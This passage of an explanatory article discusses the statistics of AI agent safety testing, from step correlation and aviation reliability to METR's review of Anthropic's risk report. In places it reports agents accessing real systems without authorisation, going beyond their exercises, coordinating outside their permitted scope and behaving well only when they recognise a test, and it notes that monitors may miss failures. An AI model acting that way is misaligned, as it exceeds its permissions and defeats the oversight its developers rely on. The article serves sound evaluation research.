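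Each of the four cases proves that the behaviour is possible. But four in 481 million is not a useful failure rate, because the scan deliberately covered many transcripts in which Claude probably had no access to real systems. The four cases are also related, since all happened in tests built by one evaluation partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the model to the open internet.

### Are 10,000 steps worth 10,000 trials?

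A long run gives an agent many chances to fail, so a clean one could be strong evidence of safety if each step were an independent trial with the same risk. Under that assumption, if an agent took 10,000 steps without doing anything destructive, the rule of three would put the risk below 3 in 10,000 per step.

Bayes' rule shows how much depends on independence. A tester who wants to know whether an agent has a certain fault can update the odds after a clean run as follows:

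$$\frac{P(\text{no fault}\mid\text{clean})}{P(\text{fault}\mid\text{clean})} = \frac{1}{P(\text{clean}\mid\text{fault})}\times\frac{P(\text{no fault})}{P(\text{fault})}$$

The formula assumes that an agent without the fault always has a clean run. Suppose the fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a failure at each step, whatever happened earlier. An agent with the fault would complete 10,000 clean steps about once in 22,000 runs, so a clean run of that length multiplies the odds that the agent does not have the fault by about 22,000.

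Now suppose that in 10% of its runs, a faulty agent misreads an instruction near the start, concludes that a folder of customer records is disposable, and eventually deletes it. In the other 90%, it reads the instruction correctly and never deletes the folder, however long the run lasts. A clean run therefore multiplies the odds that the agent has no fault by only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. A tester who was 50% sure of this before the run should be 53% sure after it.

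A million clean steps would be no stronger evidence than 10,000, and a run that ended too early for the agent to delete the folder would be weaker evidence. But 29 separate clean runs would multiply the odds by about 21, because the agent would have had 29 chances to misread the instruction.

Most real faults probably lie between these two cases. Rahman and colleagues found that wrong steps tend to follow other wrong steps, which suggests that steps within a run are far from independent. By the design effect used for related benchmark tasks, even a correlation of 0.01 makes 10,000 steps equivalent to about 99 independent ones, and adding more steps can't raise that above 100. A single run can't reveal the correlation, because measuring it requires comparing runs.

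A single long run can support a safety claim if it consists of many separate episodes. Suppose a customer-service agent handles 3,000 refund requests in a week. The scaffold starts each one with an empty history and a restored database, so a misunderstanding about one customer can't carry over to the next. If all 3,000 requests go well, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate for requests like these is below about 0.1%.

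That conclusion also requires the hazard to be stable. If the agent keeps notes between customers, one mistaken note that refunds need no approval could affect every later request. If the model is updated on Wednesday, the requests from Monday and Tuesday tested a different agent. Even when there have been no serious failures, testers can look for such problems by presenting the requests in random order and checking whether small mistakes become more common over the week or occur in clusters.

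### The argument from safety engineering

Safety engineers faced the same problem with aircraft software. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If the hazard is constant, its mean time to failure is

$$\mu = \frac{10}{-\ln(1-10^{-9})} \approx 10^{10}\ \text{hours}$$

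With $n$ copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure is $\mu/n$.

| Copies on test | Average wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate. Butler and Finelli add that the problem is harder if the risk changes during a mission. Engineers would then have to put the system into a state typical of each moment and test it from there. For an agent, testing hour 20 this way would require a realistic history of the previous 19 hours.

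They also examined several shortcuts, such as repairing each fault as it is found and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program's probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Another shortcut is to have several separately written programs check one another. If they fail independently, they should fail together extremely rarely. But Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can confirm independence by experiment at such low failure rates. The same problem arises when one language model monitors another. Suppose an agent fails in 1 run in 1,000, and its monitor missed 1 in 1,000 failures in testing. The monitor should then miss one failure per million runs, but only if it catches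 the agent's real failures as reliably as those in the test. A monitor built on the same model as the agent may overlook the same errors the agent does.

Testing can succeed if the system receives inputs rarely and each test is very quick. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with a failure rate at the aircraft target would be expected to fail once in 16 days of testing. Agent testers can shorten waits for emails or software builds, but they still have to wait for the model to generate text.

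Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion and illustrated it with data from a command-and-control system. After 40 failures, each followed by a repair, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Each further gain in reliability took proportionally more testing because the most frequent faults had tended to appear first. In data they cite on other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

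Littlewood and Strigini also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault. Engineers have to run the repaired program for a long time to be confident that it has no new fault. A new version of a model or scaffold raises the same concern, so clean runs of the old version are weaker evidence about the new one.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States had caused or suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a rate no higher than this, the cars would have to cover

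$$n=\frac{\ln(1-0.95)}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles could be enough to assess those.

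These calculations show that testing alone cannot support claims of very low failure rates, but it can support some other safety claims. Mythos 5 went beyond its exercise in about a fifth of AISI's runs, so a few dozen runs were enough to expose the problem. A company that can tolerate a failure in 1 run in 100 can test for that with about 300 clean runs. If one failure could be catastrophic and the company plans millions of runs, no feasible number of tests will show that the agent is safe enough. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international safety standard IEC 61508 acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate with statistical testing.

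### Combining tests with other evidence

A simple Bayesian calculation shows how little a clean run can support without other evidence. Suppose a tester knows nothing about an agent's hazard except that it is constant, and starts out treating all possible values as equally likely. After $t_0$ clean hours, the probability of another $t$ clean hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After running for 100 hours without a failure, the agent has a 50% chance of completing another 100 hours without one and a 9% chance of completing another 1,000. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood therefore describes the levels of reliability that engineers can scientifically justify as "relatively modest".

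But engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may know that its design is simple, have a mathematical proof of some of its properties, or have a good record with similar systems. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a full prior distribution, which assigns probabilities across all possible failure rates. Few people could justify one in detail, and different priors can lead to very different conclusions.

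Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. Suppose an assessor wants to claim that an agent fails in at most a share $b$ of runs. The assessor only has to state a confidence $\theta$, based on other evidence, that the failure rate is no higher than some smaller value $\varepsilon$. Of all the prior distributions that fit this statement, the method uses the one that leads to the least reassuring conclusion. This puts a probability of $\theta$ on a failure rate of exactly $\varepsilon$ and the rest on a rate just above $b$. After $n$ independent clean runs, the assessor's confidence in the claim is then at least

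$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

For example, suppose the claim is that the agent fails in at most 1 run in 1,000, and $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 10,000. The table shows how many clean runs the assessor needs to reach 95% confidence.

| Confidence before testing | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

The ordinary calculation, which uses no evidence besides the runs, requires 2,995 of them. Strong prior evidence therefore greatly reduces the number of runs needed, but an assessor who starts at 50% confidence needs slightly more than 2,995. A single clean run raises a confidence of 90% only to 90.01%.

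The result depends heavily on the starting confidence, which the method provides no way to check. If an assessor starts at 90% when the evidence justifies only 50%, 830 clean runs will seem to give 95% confidence but should give only 68%. If the assessor starts at 99%, the claim passes without any tests and rests entirely on the prior evidence. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini expected that combining different kinds of evidence would raise the level of reliability engineers could demonstrate, but not enough for the most demanding systems.

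High starting confidence is also harder to justify for agents than for a simple control program. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of assessing whether humans could lose control of AI is at an early stage and has no settled methods for measuring whether systems might try to undermine human control.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In practice, AI companies combine evidence with judgements of probability expressed in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk that misalignment, a model's pursuit of goals its developers did not intend, could cause catastrophic harm. It claims that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour across many situations, and unnoticed by Anthropic, is "very unlikely".

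The report supports this claim with experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the training of the current models, and an assessment of their behaviour. It judges the problem "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each. Together, these arguments can justify more confidence than any one alone, but only if they don't share a weakness. For example, if models can recognise tests, the assessment could look too favourable, and so could the experience with earlier models if it came from similar tests.

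METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or the possibility that its training had given the models good intentions.

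The reviewers considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that a higher risk would have been detected. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring of the models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Agreeing that the current risk is low therefore doesn't mean concluding that the models are aligned. A safety argument based on limited capabilities may not hold for the next model, even if that model behaves just as well in tests. Anthropic's report lists a related limitation, that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

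Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers report that they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

### When one run is enough

Some claims don't need a second run, because a program can check the result directly. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). In the same month, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents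 under one researcher wrote in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

A proof checker tests whether every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The check doesn't depend on how the agents found the proof, so the theorem would still be proved even if a second run of the same agents failed. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, but they can do that by reading the statement.

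Each project is one success at one task, so the agents' success rate on that task could be anywhere from 5% to 100% at 95% confidence. Even that range assumes the developers did not publicize the project because it succeeded. To judge how reliably agents solve problems of this kind, readers would also need to know about the failed attempts.

A correct proof is also no evidence that the agents behaved well while searching for it. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. Checking the proof can't settle this dispute or show whether an agent tried to leave its permitted environment.

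A run with 10,000 agents may not amount to 10,000 separate tests of conduct. As Bouke points out, even agents that can't communicate may share a model, an environment and a difficult task, so their behaviour may not be independent.

Successful projects may also make agents look better behaved than they are. Bouke calculates from developers' figures that agents were about 47 times as likely to coordinate outside their permitted scope on tasks they never solved as on tasks they solved. If this pattern holds elsewhere, studying only the runs that produced a proof will miss the runs in which misconduct is most likely.

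### Agents that recognise a test

Jones and colleagues point out that a test can miss failures because deployment may involve far more queries than the test did, or different ones. More runs help with the difference in scale, but they don't make the test's queries more like those in deployment.

An agent that recognises tests is an extreme case of this problem. Suppose an agent does something harmful in 10% of runs when it believes its work is real, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises the test 99% of the time, it will misbehave in only 0.1% of test runs. A tester would then need 2,995 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour, instead of 29. If a fixed feature of the test, such as an obviously invented company name, lets the agent recognise the test every time, the agent will pass every run. A million runs would then give a very precise estimate of how the agent behaves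 in tests, but no information about how it behaves elsewhere.

According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better. They disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models' awareness of being tested. Repeating the same test can't settle the question, because the newer models would keep behaving well in it under either explanation.

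Cotra raises the related concern that it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the alignment benchmarks that companies report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* also lists as a limitation of its assessment that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

An agent can also behave worse when it knows it is being tested. In the four cases of unauthorised access that Anthropic found in its own transcripts, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access. A model that believes this may attack a real system because it thinks the system is part of the exercise. Such a case shows that the model can cause real harm in a badly isolated test, but not that it would attack the same system during ordinary work.

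Testers can learn more by changing the test than by repeating it. They could give an agent the same task in two versions, one obviously artificial and one built from the files and messages of a real project, and run each version many times. If the agent breaks the rules more often in the realistic version, it probably behaved well in the artificial one at least partly because it recognised the test. If it behaves equally well in both, it may be safe, or it may have recognised both as tests.

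Monitoring real deployments avoids part of this problem, because the work is real even if the agent suspects otherwise. But an agent may also behave differently when it knows someone is monitoring it, and a failure in deployment can harm people before anyone learns from it.
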